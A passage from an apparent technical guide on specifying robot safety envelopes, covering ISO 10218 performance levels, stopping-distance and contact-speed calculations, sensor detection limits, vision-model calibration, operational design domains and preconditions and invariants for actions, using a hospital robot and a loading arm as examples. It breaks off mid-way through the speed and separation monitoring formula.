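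The performance level (PL) depends on the quality of the components and the design of the circuit. Ferraro and colleagues at Italy's workers' compensation authority write that a single channel without monitoring is enough for PL b. In that design, one broken component can disable the safety function, and nobody may notice until they need it. To reach PL d, designers add automatic tests that detect faults or a second channel that still works when the first has failed.

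The lowest-rated part of a safety function limits the rating of the whole function. Ferraro and colleagues consider a stop function in which the robot's part has PL b and the gripper's part has PL c. If the designer doesn't know the individual failure rates, they can claim at most PL b for the combined function. A better gripper wouldn't change this, because the robot's own circuit has the lower rating.

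Performance levels cover equipment failures, not mistakes in the values the equipment enforces. If somebody types 2.5 m/s instead of 0.25 m/s, a speed limit rated PL e will still allow the robot to move at 2.5 m/s.

### What changed in ISO 10218 in 2025

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required a few safety functions, while Part 1 of the 2025 edition requires more than 20, according to Nelson Shea. Many of the new requirements were already implied. For example, the earlier edition never stated a safety factor for lifting, although a robot without one would hardly have worked. Explicit functions make an envelope easier to write because an integrator can cite a named function with a stated reliability, such as "stopping distance limiting, PL d".

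The required reliability now depends on the function. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of the relevant international committee, explains that the old edition required PL d and a fault-tolerant design for all functions, while the new one assigns each function a default level. The default is PL c for an emergency stop, which a person triggers, and PL d for the 250 mm/s speed limit and for a protective stop, which a device such as a scanner triggers. Protective stops probably have the higher default because workers rely on the scanner every time they approach, while the emergency button is a backup. Designers may deviate from a default if they do a more extensive risk assessment.

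The contents list of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) marks the annex containing these levels as normative, so it is part of the requirements. IBF Solutions calls the annex informative, which would make it guidance.

The second change is the division of robots into two classes. To be in Class I, a robot must meet three criteria, which Ferraro and colleagues take from the final draft:

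- The moving parts weigh 10 kg or less.
- The tool centre point cannot move faster than 250 mm/s.
- The robot cannot exert a force of more than 50 N.

All other robots are in Class II. The class depends on what the robot can do without any safety function restricting it, so setting a speed limit of 250 mm/s on a fast robot doesn't put it in Class I. The safety functions of a Class I robot need only PL b, because the robot remains slow and weak even if they fail. The 50 N limit is below the force at which pain began in every part of the body that researchers at the University of Mainz tested.

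The loading arm must be in Class II because lifting a 12 kg blank takes about 118 N, which makes the arm too strong for Class I. The hospital robot's arm would probably be in Class II as well, because the weight includes the base if the base moves during use. A Class I robot can still need further protection if its tool is dangerous, since a blade can cut someone with much less than 50 N.

The third change concerns robots that share space with people. Most of the requirements for them have moved from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification, to the second part of ISO 10218. The new edition covers three methods. In hand-guided control, a person moves the robot by hand. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot depending on its distance from people. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it gentle enough not to cause injury.

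IBF Solutions reports that the European Union listed both parts as harmonised standards under the Machinery Directive in September 2026. Authorities therefore presume that a machine built to these standards meets the legal requirements they cover. The Machinery Regulation replaces the directive in January 2027.

ISO 10218 doesn't cover the hospital robot because the robot comes into contact with the public. Part 2 of the standard also excludes healthcare and the hazards of a mobile platform's movement. The standard's methods for calculating and recording limits are still useful in a hospital, but following them doesn't show that the robot is safe around patients.

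### Stopping distance

A robot covers some distance between detecting a problem and standing still. During its reaction time *t*, it continues at its original speed *v* and travels *v*·*t*. It then brakes with a deceleration *a*. If the deceleration is constant, braking takes *v*/*a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, which adds *v*²/(2*a*). The total stopping distance is:

*d* = *v*·*t* + *v*²/(2*a*)

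At 1 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.2 s and a deceleration of 1 m/s², the hospital robot needs 0.7 m to stop. It travels 0.2 m before braking begins and 0.5 m while braking. At half the speed, it needs about 0.23 m, because the reaction distance halves and the braking distance falls to a quarter.

The formula can also give the highest safe speed for a known distance:

*v* = √(*a*²*t*² + 2*ad*) − *at*

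If the robot can see only 0.4 m ahead as it leaves a lift, it should drive no faster than about 0.72 m/s, assuming any obstacle is stationary. A person walking towards the robot reduces the distance it has to stop, and speed and separation monitoring accounts for this.

The load and the floor can matter more than the speed. Suppose the robot weighs 100 kg and its brakes provide a constant force of 100 N:

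| Situation at 1 m/s | Deceleration | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| Empty, level floor | 1.00 m/s² | 0.70 m |
| Carrying 50 kg, level floor | 0.67 m/s² | 0.95 m |
| Empty, down a 5% ramp | 0.51 m/s² | 1.18 m |
| Carrying 50 kg, down a 5% ramp | 0.18 m/s² | About 3 m |

The load alone adds 0.25 m to the stopping distance and the ramp alone adds about 0.5 m, but together they more than quadruple it. An integrator who tests the two separately and adds the results would badly underestimate the distance. At 0.3 m/s, the loaded robot stops on the ramp within about 0.3 m, so a lower speed limit there solves the problem.

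An arm's deceleration also depends on its posture, because an outstretched arm is harder to stop than a folded one. A formula with a single value of *a* is therefore too simple for the loading arm, and its stopping distance has to be measured. ISO 10218-1 has a normative annex on measuring stopping time and distance, and it also lists safety functions that limit both. Such a function typically slows the arm whenever its speed, load and posture would otherwise make it stop too late.

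### How fast a robot may touch someone

With power and force limiting, the integrator has to find a speed that keeps a collision below the onset of pain. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive this speed from a simple model. In their model, a robot with effective mass *m*R (the mass that takes part in the impact) moves at speed *v* towards a stationary person. The body part it hits has effective mass *m*H, and the soft tissue between them acts as a spring with stiffness *k*.

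The tissue compresses most at the moment when the robot and the person are moving at the same speed. By conservation of momentum, that speed is *m*R*v*/(*m*R + *m*H). The two together then have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the impact, and the difference is stored in the compressed tissue:

½*m*R*v*² − ½(*m*R + *m*H)·(*m*R*v*/(*m*R + *m*H))² = ½*μv*², where *μ* = *m*R*m*H/(*m*R + *m*H)

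The quantity *μ* is called the reduced mass and is always smaller than either of the two masses. A spring that pushes back with force *F* stores an energy of *F*²/(2*k*). If *F* is the highest force that the body part tolerates, setting the two energies equal gives the highest permissible speed:

*v* = *F*/√(*μk*)

Suppose the loading arm's moving parts weigh 20 kg and its gripper weighs 2 kg. ISO/TS 15066 estimates the effective mass as half the moving mass plus the load, which includes the gripper, so *m*R is 12 kg. For a brief impact on the chest, with *F* = 280 N, *k* = 25 N/mm (25,000 N/m) and *m*H = 40 kg, the reduced mass is about 9.2 kg and the permissible speed is about 0.58 m/s. If the arm is holding an 8 kg blank, its effective mass rises to 20 kg and the permissible speed falls to about 0.49 m/s.

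Engineers commonly quote these three chest values from ISO/TS 15066, and Zanella and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 carried the contact limits over unchanged into Annex M. However, their figures for a Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm with an effective mass of 5.5 kg, imply about 0.88 m/s for the chest, while the values above give 0.80 m/s, so at least one of their inputs must be different. An integrator should therefore copy the inputs directly from Annex M and record the edition alongside the limit.

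The edition matters because the limits may change. Work on a new standard for biomechanical thresholds began in June 2025, according to *Collaborative Safety*, a project entry from DIN, Germany's standards body. The current limits draw on the Mainz study, which measured when 100 healthy adults began to feel pain under slow, steady pressure. For impacts shorter than half a second, the specification doubles the permitted force for most parts of the body. Since pain usually begins before injury, the limits leave some margin for a healthy worker, but the study is weak evidence of what is safe for a child or a patient recovering from chest surgery.

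The simple estimate of the robot's effective mass is also an approximation, since the effective mass depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the impact. Zanella and colleagues calculated it for many postures of the Panda and found that the permitted speed for chest contact could be about 1.75 times higher on average than with the simple estimate. In some postures, though, the simple estimate is too low and allows the robot to move too fast.

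### Clamping, sharp edges and the face

The speeds above assume that the person can move away with the impact. If the arm traps the worker's chest against the machine tool, the body can't recoil, so the tissue has to absorb all the robot's energy. In the formula, *m*H becomes infinite and *μ* becomes equal to *m*R. The doubled force limit doesn't apply either, because the pressure can last, so *F* falls to 140 N. Both changes reduce the permissible speed:

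| Load in the gripper | Effective mass of the arm | Chest free to recoil | Chest clamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 kg | 0.58 m/s | 0.26 m/s |
| 8 kg blank | 20 kg | 0.49 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| 12 kg blank | 24 kg | 0.46 m/s | 0.18 m/s |

ISO/TS 15066 reduces the force for clamped contact but leaves the human mass unchanged. Zanella and colleagues argue that it may therefore underestimate the risk, especially for the neck, arms and hands. Their argument seems right for the loading arm, where the most likely accident is probably a hand caught between the gripper and the tray.

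A clamped person also needs protection after the impact. The formula assumes no outside force acts during the collision, but the motors may keep pushing. The envelope therefore needs a separate force limit, and the robot needs a way to release someone it has trapped.

Sharp edges concentrate force on a small area. The highest tolerable force is the tolerable pressure multiplied by the contact area, so when pressure is the limiting factor, the permissible speed is proportional to the area. If a blank touches the worker with an edge that has a tenth of the area assumed in the calculation, the speed has to fall to a tenth. Rounding or covering the edge is usually more practical than slowing the robot that much. The formula does not work for a knife or a needle, because it models the skin as a spring and has no term for cutting.

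The face tolerates much less than the chest, and its force limit doesn't double for brief impacts. For the Panda, using the simple estimate of its mass, Zanella and colleagues give a speed limit of about 0.15 m/s for the face, or 0.10 m/s if the head is clamped. If the robot can't tell which part of the body it might hit, they recommend using the limit for the most sensitive part, typically the face. The worker beside the loading arm bends over the tray to refill it, so the chest limit is appropriate only if the layout keeps the worker's head away from the arm. In the hospital, a gripper at the height of an adult's chest may be level with a child's face.

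The formula also doesn't cover what happens after the impact. For a hospital robot with an effective mass of 100 kg, it allows a contact speed of about 0.33 m/s at the chest. At the moment of greatest compression, robot and patient would both be moving at about 0.24 m/s. A healthy adult would take a step back, but a patient on crutches could fall and be injured much more seriously than by the contact itself. For this robot, the envelope should aim to prevent contact and treat the contact-speed limit as a backup.

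### New tools and workpieces

Each of these limits is valid only for a particular tool and workpiece. ISO's definition of a robot application includes the workpieces and the task program as well as the robot and its tool. Fitting a longer gripper or switching to a heavier blank therefore changes the application, even if the robot's settings stay the same.

If a robot gets a longer gripper and the controller's settings aren't updated, the controller underestimates the speed of the tip. Suppose the arm turns its gripper around the wrist, and the controller is set up for a tip 0.2 m from the joint. If the new gripper puts the tip 0.4 m away, the controller calculates 250 mm/s when the tip is moving at 500 mm/s. The software limits on space are wrong too, because the new tip extends beyond the sphere that represents the old gripper.

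A workpiece heavier than the payload setting distorts the arm's measurement of force. Many arms detect contact by comparing the measured load on their joints with the load expected from their own weight and payload. If the payload setting is 8 kg but the workpiece weighs 12 kg, the difference of about 39 N looks like a person pressing down on the gripper, and the arm may stop when no one is touching it. If the gripper comes down on a worker's hand, the extra weight can hide up to 39 N of the hand's upward push. Hyundai Robotics therefore lists the tool data and the torque sensors among the things to check before using the safety functions.

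The heavier blank also increases the stopping distance and, as shown above, lowers the permissible contact speed from 0.49 to 0.46 m/s. A sharper blank may lower that speed much further.

Comparing checksums can't detect a changed gripper or blank, because the stored settings stay the same. The envelope therefore has to specify the tool and the heaviest workpiece for which each limit is valid, and the robot should confirm both before it moves at full speed. The loading arm could read an identification chip in the gripper, then lift each blank a few centimetres at low speed and weigh it. If a blank weighs more than 12.2 kg, the arm puts it back and calls the worker.

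## Perception limits and the description of the environment

A hospital robot that needs 0.7 m to stop has to detect obstacles from at least that far away. The same laser scanner may detect a leg at 3 m but miss a glass door. An envelope therefore needs to specify what the robot can detect, and in what surroundings, as precisely as it specifies speed and force.

### What a detection limit has to contain

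"The robot detects people" is too vague to test. These illustrative entries for two of the hospital robot's sensors are specific enough:

| Field | Laser scanner on the base | Camera on the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Upright matt black cylinder, 70 mm across | Lever handle of the type on the ward doors |
| Range | Up to 3 m | 0.4 to 1.2 m |
| Field of view | 240° in one plane, 190 mm above the floor | 60° in front of the gripper |
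| Delay | 0.1 s | 0.3 s |
| Position error | 50 mm | 10 mm |
| Surroundings | Indoors, no direct sunlight on the scanner | 100 to 1,000 lux, nothing hanging on the handle |
| Misses | None in 300 trials | 1 in 200 attempts |

During the 0.3 s delay, someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers about half a metre, so the camera's result shows where that person was, not where they are now. Position error also needs a margin. DGUV, the German social accident insurance organisation, points out that laser scanners are mainly instruments for measuring distance and that their readings are imprecise at the fringes. Users have to enlarge the detection zone by the amount the manufacturer specifies.

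The smallest object a laser scanner can reliably detect gets larger with distance. The scanner on Omron's LD-250, a mobile transport robot, takes 601 readings across 240°, or one every 0.4°. At 3 m, the limit of its safety function, neighbouring beams are about 21 mm apart, so at least three of them hit a leg 70 mm wide. At 15 m, the gap is about 105 mm, so the leg can fit between two beams.

Dark surfaces return less light. One scanner's data sheet on DirectIndustry gives a range of 6.25 m for objects that reflect at least 1.8% of the light, and up to 20 m for objects 150 mm square that reflect at least 10%. This is why testers use matt black test objects. In a check described in the German guidance *Laser scanner*, they place a matt black cylinder with its axis on the boundary of the protective field.

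A scanner that detects the cylinder in every trial may still miss it sometimes. With a 1% miss rate, it would have about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). With a 10% miss rate, it would have a similar chance of passing 30. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) describes how a panel chose safety tests for service robots. For a robot with a laser scanner, the panel chose to test object detection, the emergency stop and the robot's behaviour at the edge of a stair. Such tests can reveal that a function is missing, but it would take hundreds of repetitions to show that a function rarely fails.

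### Detecting people in front of driverless trucks

ISO 3691-4 is the safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, including mobile robots in factories and warehouses. According to TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a truck must stop before its rigid parts or its load touch a stationary person. The older European standard, EN 1525, only required the detector to generate a signal that enabled the brakes to stop the truck. Manufacturers must now assess detection and braking together, and both must reach performance level d (PL d).

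The word "stationary" limits the requirement considerably. TÜV Rheinland notes that the standard does not cover people who approach the truck or step sideways into its path. A robot that needs 0.7 m to stop can meet the requirement and still hit a nurse who steps out of a doorway 0.4 m in front of it.

The standard does not fully cover the hospital robot. The final draft of its second edition (ISO, 2023) excludes the additional hazards of trucks intended for public zones and of work under specific hygiene requirements. For public zones, it refers readers to ISO 13482, a standard for personal care robots.

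The established test bodies for automated guided vehicles are two cylinders. EN 1525 and the American standard B56.5 use the same sizes (Norcross, Bostelman and Falco, 2015, *Automated Guided Vehicle Bumper Test Method Development*). One cylinder is 200 mm in diameter and 600 mm long and lies across the vehicle's path. The other is 70 mm in diameter and 400 mm tall and stands upright. According to ASTM's standard set of test objects (2022), they represent a torso and a standing person's leg. The set also includes a flat plate to represent highly reflective obstacles.

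A scanner 190 mm above the floor only just detects the lying cylinder, because its scanning plane is 10 mm below the cylinder's top. If a heavy load at the back tilts the scanner up by half a degree, the plane passes over the cylinder until the robot is about 1.15 m away. With a 50 kg load, the robot needs 0.95 m to stop from 1 m/s. An arm stretched out on the floor is below the plane at any distance.

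People in hospitals also use equipment that the cylinders don't represent. BSI's *Safety of machinery safety related sensors used for the protection of persons* notes that robots in public places may have to detect wheelchairs, walking sticks and infusion stands. ASTM's set also includes infusion stands. At 3 m, where the beams are 21 mm apart, the scanner can miss a pole 15 mm thick even though it detects the patient holding it.

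### What a floor-level scanner misses

MiR's *Obstacle detection* describes a mobile robot with safety scanners 200 mm above the floor and 3D cameras at the front. The manual's warnings translate easily to a hospital:

| Hazard | Safety scanners | 3D cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Table top at chest height | Not detected unless the legs cross the plane | Usually detected in front of the robot, but thin edges are unreliable |
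| Box 100 mm high | Not detected | Detected in front of the robot |
| Glass door | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Descending stairs | Not detected | Not detected |
| Strong direct light | Can produce phantom obstacles | Can produce phantom obstacles |

The cameras miss objects on the floor that are less than 30 mm high, and this threshold rises by 10 mm for every metre from the robot.

MiR tells users not to count the cameras as protection for people in a risk assessment, so an integrator can't use them to make up for the scanners' blind areas, even though they often detect what the scanners miss. SICK's *High-tech integration made easy* (2023) advertises a 3D safety camera for obstacles above the scanning plane. But DGUV notes that ISO 13855, the standard for positioning protective sensors, doesn't specify how to position 3D detection zones, so the integrator has to work out and justify the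 distances.

MiR recommends physical barriers, such as bollards, at stairs. A robot manual on ManualsHive requires barriers to be at least 190 mm tall so that the laser can detect them. The manual for Omron's HD-1500, also on ManualsHive, requires them to withstand a fully loaded robot at top speed.

### Safety-rated sensors and learned vision

A safety-rated sensor has specified behaviour when it fails. If a safety scanner detects an internal fault, it switches off its output and the robot stops. One scanner listed on DirectIndustry has a rated probability of dangerous failure of 9 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or about one failure in 1,270 years of continuous operation.

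That figure doesn't cover glass doors, because a scanner that misses one is working as designed. It also doesn't apply to every building. RCC Safety's *Ensuring the Safe Detection of Persons w/ 2D LIDAR* (2019) explains that the standard for these sensors uses conditions typical of indoor industrial sites. Conditions in a hospital entrance hall with a glass roof and low winter sun may be quite different.

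A learned vision model is a program fitted to example images, such as a neural network that labels people and objects. It can distinguish a child from a linen trolley, which a scanner cannot do from a few points in one plane. But nobody can specify in advance how the model will fail. It can label a patient under a blanket as an empty bed, with a confidence score of 0.98, even when its camera and computer are working perfectly.

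| | Safety scanner | Learned vision model |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Distance to surfaces in one plane | Labels and positions, with confidence scores |
| Stated capability | Object size, range and reflectance | Accuracy on a set of test images |
| Typical dangerous error | An object outside the plane, or glass | A wrong label with a high score |
| Reaction to an internal fault | The robot stops | None, unless engineers add a check |

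A robot can use both a learned model and a safety scanner if the model cannot weaken the scanner's protection. Pilz's *Safety on Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021) describes a person standing at the side of an aisle. Navigation software without a safety rating plans a route around the person. The vehicle slows down and switches its scanner to smaller protective fields, and engineers have to verify both the slowdown and the switching. If the software steers too close to the person, the scanner still stops the vehicle.

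The same approach works for the hospital robot. When its vision model detects a child, the robot slows down. When the model detects nobody, the scanner's stop zone stays active. A false detection therefore slows the robot unnecessarily. If the model misses a child, the scanner still provides the same protection as it would without the model. This approach isn't enough for an action such as swinging a door at chest height, where the scanner offers no protection. The envelope should identify every condition that depends on the model alone.

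### Calibration

A model's confidence score is useful only if it matches how often the model is right. A model is calibrated if, for every score *p*:

P(correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*

Of all the results with a score of 0.9, for example, 90% should be correct. Engineers test this by grouping results with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with its actual accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

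ECE = Σ (*n*b/*N*) · |accuracy*b* − confidence*b*|

Here *n*b is the number of results in group *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose the hospital robot's model labels 1,000 doorways as clear (the figures are illustrative):

| Confidence | Doorways | Actually clear | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 800 | 760 | 95% | 4 points |
| 0.70 | 200 | 150 | 75% | 5 points |

The expected calibration error is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 4.2 percentage points. The formula adds the two gaps together, although they have opposite consequences. At 0.70, the model is too cautious, which only wastes time. At 0.99, an integrator who trusted the score would expect 8 occupied doorways but find 40. For an envelope, the error rate among the doorways the robot would enter is therefore more useful than the overall average.

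A perfectly calibrated model can still be unsafe. If a robot passes 200 doorways a day and acts each time on a calibrated confidence score of 0.99, it will be wrong about twice a day. Calibration is also an average over the test images, so a model can be calibrated overall but overconfident about children if few of the images include them.

### Out-of-distribution detection

A model calibrated on test images may not be well calibrated on images of a different kind. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to recognise inputs that differ from the model's training data. The software scores how unusual each image is and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. It can miss an unusual image or raise a false alarm about an ordinary one, and moving the threshold to reduce one error increases the other.

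False alarms outnumber real ones when unusual images are rare. Suppose the robot evaluates 10,000 images a day, 10 of them unusual, and the detector catches 95% of the unusual images but also raises a false alarm for 5% of the others. Each day it will catch 9 or 10 unusual images and raise about 500 false alarms. Fewer than 2% of the alarms will be real, so if the robot called a nurse each time, the nurses would soon stop paying attention. Reporting only the 95% detection rate would hide this problem.

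How unusual an image is doesn't determine whether the model interprets it correctly or whether the conditions are within the ODD. The model may recognise a doorway despite new wallpaper but miss a person in an ordinary corridor. A dark corridor may appear in thousands of training images and still be too dark for the camera to meet its stated limits.

### The ODD as a structured description

The "surroundings" row in the first table covers a few conditions for each sensor, while an ODD covers the whole robot. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, distinguishes the ODD from the operational domain, which describes the surroundings in general. The operational domain consists of attributes, such as road type or the presence of pedestrians, each with a set of possible values. If *D*₁ to *D*ₙ are those sets, the operational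 domain contains every combination:

OD = *D*₁ × *D*₂ × … × *D*ₙ

The ODD is a subset of these combinations, which Shakeri specifies with statements that consist of an attribute, a relation and a value. His example is a vehicle that may drive only on motorways, without pedestrians and at up to 60 km/h. For the hospital robot, some statements could be:

- Floor slope ≤ 5%
- Corridor width ≥ 1.5 m
- Illuminance ≥ 100 lux
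- Unprotected descending stairs = false

The robot is inside its ODD when all the statements are true. Shakeri points out that the ODD changes whenever the robot's sensors change, because the values depend on the robot's capabilities. A hospital that replaces the robot's camera may need a new illuminance limit even if the building stays the same.

ISO 34503 provides a hierarchy of attributes for automated road vehicles and a format for defining an ODD. Shakeri argues that its taxonomy actually classifies the operational domain, since an ODD belongs to one particular system. According to ASAM, an association that develops standards for the car industry, ISO 34503 uses the taxonomy of the British specification PAS 1883. This has three main branches:

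- Scenery includes zones, roads, junctions and structures.
- Environmental conditions include weather, dust, lighting and connectivity.
- Dynamic elements include traffic and the vehicle itself.

ISO 34503 doesn't cover basic test procedures for ODD attributes or requirements for monitoring them (ISO, 2023). An ODD can therefore conform to the standard and still include an attribute that no sensor on the vehicle measures.

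ASAM's concept for OpenODD is a language that both people and software can read. Software could use it to check whether a test scenario lies inside the ODD, or to identify which scenarios a new version of the ODD adds. ASAM also lists the need for a clear criterion for detecting, while driving, that the vehicle is unintentionally leaving its ODD.

ASAM acknowledges that no list of attributes can be exhaustive. It asks instead that an ODD be complete relative to its list, with a sharp boundary for every attribute. Permissive and restrictive definitions help fill the gaps, much as default-permit and default-prohibit do for actions, but they can apply only to attributes on the list. If the list has no entry for mirrors, the ODD doesn't specify whether the robot may drive along a mirrored wall.

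### What a road taxonomy lacks in a mine

*A Context-Specific Operational Design Domain for Underground Mining (ODD-UM)* (Castellanos-Ardila, Punnekkat and colleagues, 2022) adapts the PAS 1883 taxonomy to mines. It compares the taxonomy with ISO 17757, a safety standard for autonomous earth-moving and mining machines, and adds what was missing. The taxonomy's three branches still applied to mines, but many of the details within them did not.

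| Branch | Additions for mines | What a hospital might add |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Access-controlled zones, loading and dumping areas, meeting zones, emergency exits | Lifts, automatic doors, isolation rooms, glass partitions |
| Environmental conditions | Electrical supply, ventilation, tunnel lights, links to the supervisor system | Wet floors after cleaning, sunlight through windows, wireless coverage in lifts |
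| Dynamic elements | Maximum speed and size of the machine, size of the load | Moving beds, people with crutches, infusion stands |

The last column is an illustration and is not part of ODD-UM. The additions for mines come from particular hazards. Tunnels often have one lane for both directions, so vehicles need places to pass each other. A load that is too tall can hit the roof or the electricity cables. Rain is of little use as an attribute inside a mine, but it can still flood the ground.

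ISO 17757 also lists conditions that impair perception, including dust, fog, poor lighting, uneven ground and holes. These conditions are normal in a mine, so excluding them all would prevent the machine from working there. Sometimes it is easier to change the surroundings. For example, *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment* (2025) recommends permanent lighting on construction sites so that robots can move more easily and safely.

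ODD-UM shows how to find missing attributes with a checklist, but completing the checklist doesn't establish that the attributes are sufficient. Castellanos-Ardila and colleagues selected its items using a standard and data from the mining sector, so the checklist could omit a hazard that is absent from both.

### From an attribute to a condition

Engineers can turn the ODD's lighting entry into a limit the robot can check by testing the arm's camera. Suppose they find that the camera locates door handles within its 10 mm error limit between 100 and 1,000 lux. Below 100 lux, the error grows and the gripper may catch a sleeve hanging beside the handle.

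1. The ODD attribute is illuminance, with a permitted range of 100 to 1,000 lux.
2. The perception limit is "locates a lever handle to within 10 mm at 100 to 1,000 lux".
3. The condition is "before reaching for the handle, the light sensor reads at least 110 lux".

The threshold is 110 lux because this sensor can read up to 10% too high, so a reading of 100 could mean only 91 lux. The upper limit needs a similar margin. A light sensor on the robot's base measures the light in the corridor, but the handle may be in the shadow of the robot's arm. Mounting the sensor beside the camera helps, but it still can't measure the light in the room behind the door.

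Robots have no suitable sensor for some attributes of their environment. A robot can't detect unprotected stairs around a corner, for example, so the hospital has to install barriers and keep a record that they are in place. The robot checks that record, which is only as current as the last inspection.

### Leaving the ODD without noticing

Let *x* be the actual state of the surroundings and *x̂* the robot's estimate of it. The robot has left its ODD when *x* is outside, but it can react only when *x̂* is outside. The dangerous case is:

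*x* ∉ ODD and *x̂* ∈ ODD

A condition that makes the surroundings unsuitable for a robot may also distort the sensor readings that should reveal it. For example, a scanner can return the same readings for a newly installed glass partition as for an empty corridor, so nothing in the readings triggers the robot to slow down. Thick dust is easier to handle when it produces an obvious disturbance, such as close-range readings in every direction.

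Combining sensors can reduce missed detections if the sensors fail for different reasons. Suppose two sensors each miss glass on 1 in 10 approaches. If their errors are independent, both miss it on 1 in 100. If both tend to miss the same panes, the rate stays close to 1 in 10. MiR's scanners and cameras both have trouble with glass, and neither detects descending stairs, so combining them adds little protection against either hazard. An ultrasonic sensor would help with glass because it uses sound, though soft curtains can absorb the signal.

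Geofences, which are boundaries on the robot's map, don't require the robot to recognise the hazard. If the hospital marks the glass-walled atrium as forbidden, the robot stays out even if it can't detect the glass. But the robot must locate itself correctly. MiR warns that its forbidden zones aren't safety-rated, because localisation errors or mechanical faults can let the robot drive into one. A geofence also won't keep the robot away from a partition that a builder put up this morning outside the marked area.

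The robot can also treat an unknown value as outside the ODD. Each statement in the ODD is then true, false or unknown, and the robot continues only if all of them are true. Readings need an expiry time, or an old value will hide that a sensor has stopped reporting. Treating unknown values this way makes the robot less available. With 20 attributes, each known 99.5% of the time and failing independently, all of them are known only about 90% of the time (0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.90). The robot would count as outside its ODD the other 10% of the time, usually without any actual danger.

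The rule covers missing values but not wrong ones. In the corridor with the new glass partition, the scanner returns a definite but wrong reading, so the robot evaluates "path clear" as true. The rule also does not cover attributes that nobody listed, because they have no value that could be unknown.

People therefore have to keep comparing the ODD with the building. *Defining operating scenarios* (Fogliazza, Calegari and colleagues) reports an experiment with robots working beside people in which the assumptions about the environment held only partly. It recommends monitoring and using the results to revise those assumptions. In a hospital, the building department could report every new partition before the robot's next delivery, and staff could review the ODD whenever the robot touches something it should have detected.

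## Writing the conditions under which an action may run

Suppose an envelope lets a hospital robot open the supply-room door if nobody is standing within the door's swing. The robot checks, finds the area clear and starts to pull, but two seconds later a porter walks into the door's path. The robot met the condition when it started, so the envelope also has to specify whether the condition still applies while the door is moving.

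A precondition must be true before an action starts, and an invariant must stay true while the action runs. "The floor is empty" should be both, but many conditions should be only one. "The door is closed" is a sensible precondition for opening the door but a useless invariant, because opening the door makes it false. "The arm pulls with less than 30 N" should be only an invariant, because it doesn't matter until the gripper is holding the handle. To decide whether a precondition should also be an invariant, the author can ask whether it could become false during the action and whether the robot should then behave differently. For example, "the delivery order is active" may only need to be a precondition, because if someone cancels the order while the door is half open, finishing the movement is probably safer than stopping.

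In simulated trials by Qin and colleagues, methods that checked requests only before an action started missed every violation that began later, such as a person entering the workspace. Their design, which keeps checking during the action, detected about 61% of these violations. Methods without a monitor had no way to detect them, and the 61% is close to the 60% average detection probability the researchers had set for the simulation. The trials illustrate why invariants need continuous checks, but they don't show how reliable a real monitor would be.

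### What makes a condition usable

A program can evaluate a condition only if it has a measurable signal, a threshold with a margin, an update rate, an expiry time and a rule for missing data. Here are two illustrative conditions, a precondition for the hospital robot and an invariant for the loading arm:

| Field | The delivery order is current | The arm keeps its distance from people |
|---|---|---|
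| Signal | Order status in the hospital's delivery system | Distance to the nearest person, from a safety scanner |
| Threshold with margin | "Open", with at least 5 minutes left | At least 1.42 m when the arm moves at 1 m/s |
| Update rate | Once, just before the start | 50 times a second |
| Expiry time | 60 s | 0.06 s |
| Missing data | Do not start; ask the system again | Treat the person as too close |

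The scanner sends a reading every 0.02 s, so the arm keeps working if one reading is lost but reacts if the scanner fails. An expiry time of 60 s would be far too long here, because a person could cross the whole cell in that time. For the delivery order, 0.06 s would be too short, since the hospital's network probably couldn't meet it.

When data is missing, refusing to start a delivery only causes a delay, but interrupting a movement can itself be dangerous. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* therefore calls for the entry for every condition a robot monitors to also include a response with a deadline and who has the authority to confirm or resolve the event.

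### Rewriting "when the area is clear"

Authors often start with a condition such as "open the door when the area is clear". For the supply room, they could make it checkable in six steps:

1. "The area" becomes the floor that the door sweeps, a quarter-circle with a radius of 0.9 m.
2. "Clear" becomes free of people and whatever they are using, such as crutches. The sensors can't reliably tell these from other things, so the condition has to cover every object.
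3. The scanner on the robot's base sees only one plane near the floor, so the hospital adds a presence sensor above the door.
4. A reading may be up to 0.15 s old, and the robot needs another 0.25 s to stop the door. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.64 m in that time. Adding 50 mm for position error gives 0.69 m, which the author rounds up to 0.7 m.
5. Both sensors send 20 readings a second. A missing or expired reading counts as an object.
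6. The condition applies from one second before the arm pulls the handle until the door stops moving.

The robot would then never open the door, because it stands beside the door and the presence sensor detects it. The sensor would also detect the moving door. The author has to exclude both:

"From one second before the arm pulls the handle until the door stops moving, the base scanner and the sensor above the door detect no object within 0.7 m of the door's swing except the robot and the door. A reading that is missing or more than 0.15 s old counts as an object."

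This exclusion creates a weakness, since a small child standing right against the robot may look like part of it. The integrator has to test that case with the real sensors.

### Speed and separation monitoring

The 0.7 m margin at the door is a simple version of a calculation that robot standards use for arms working near people. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot must always be far enough from a person to stop before they touch. The required distance is:

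*S* = *S*h + *S*r + *S*s + *C* + *Z*d + *Z*r

*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) explains the terms, using the technical specification ISO/TS 15066:

- *S*h = *v*h(*T*r + *T*s) is how far the person moves, at speed *v*h, while the robot reacts for a time *T*r and then brakes for a time *T*s.
- *S*r = *v*r*T*r is how far the robot moves towards the person, at speed *v*r, before it begins to brake.
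- *S*s is how far the robot moves while braking. With constant deceleration, this is ½*v*r*T*s.
- *C* is the intrusion distance, which allows for a hand or arm that gets past the edge of the detection zone before the sensor reports it.
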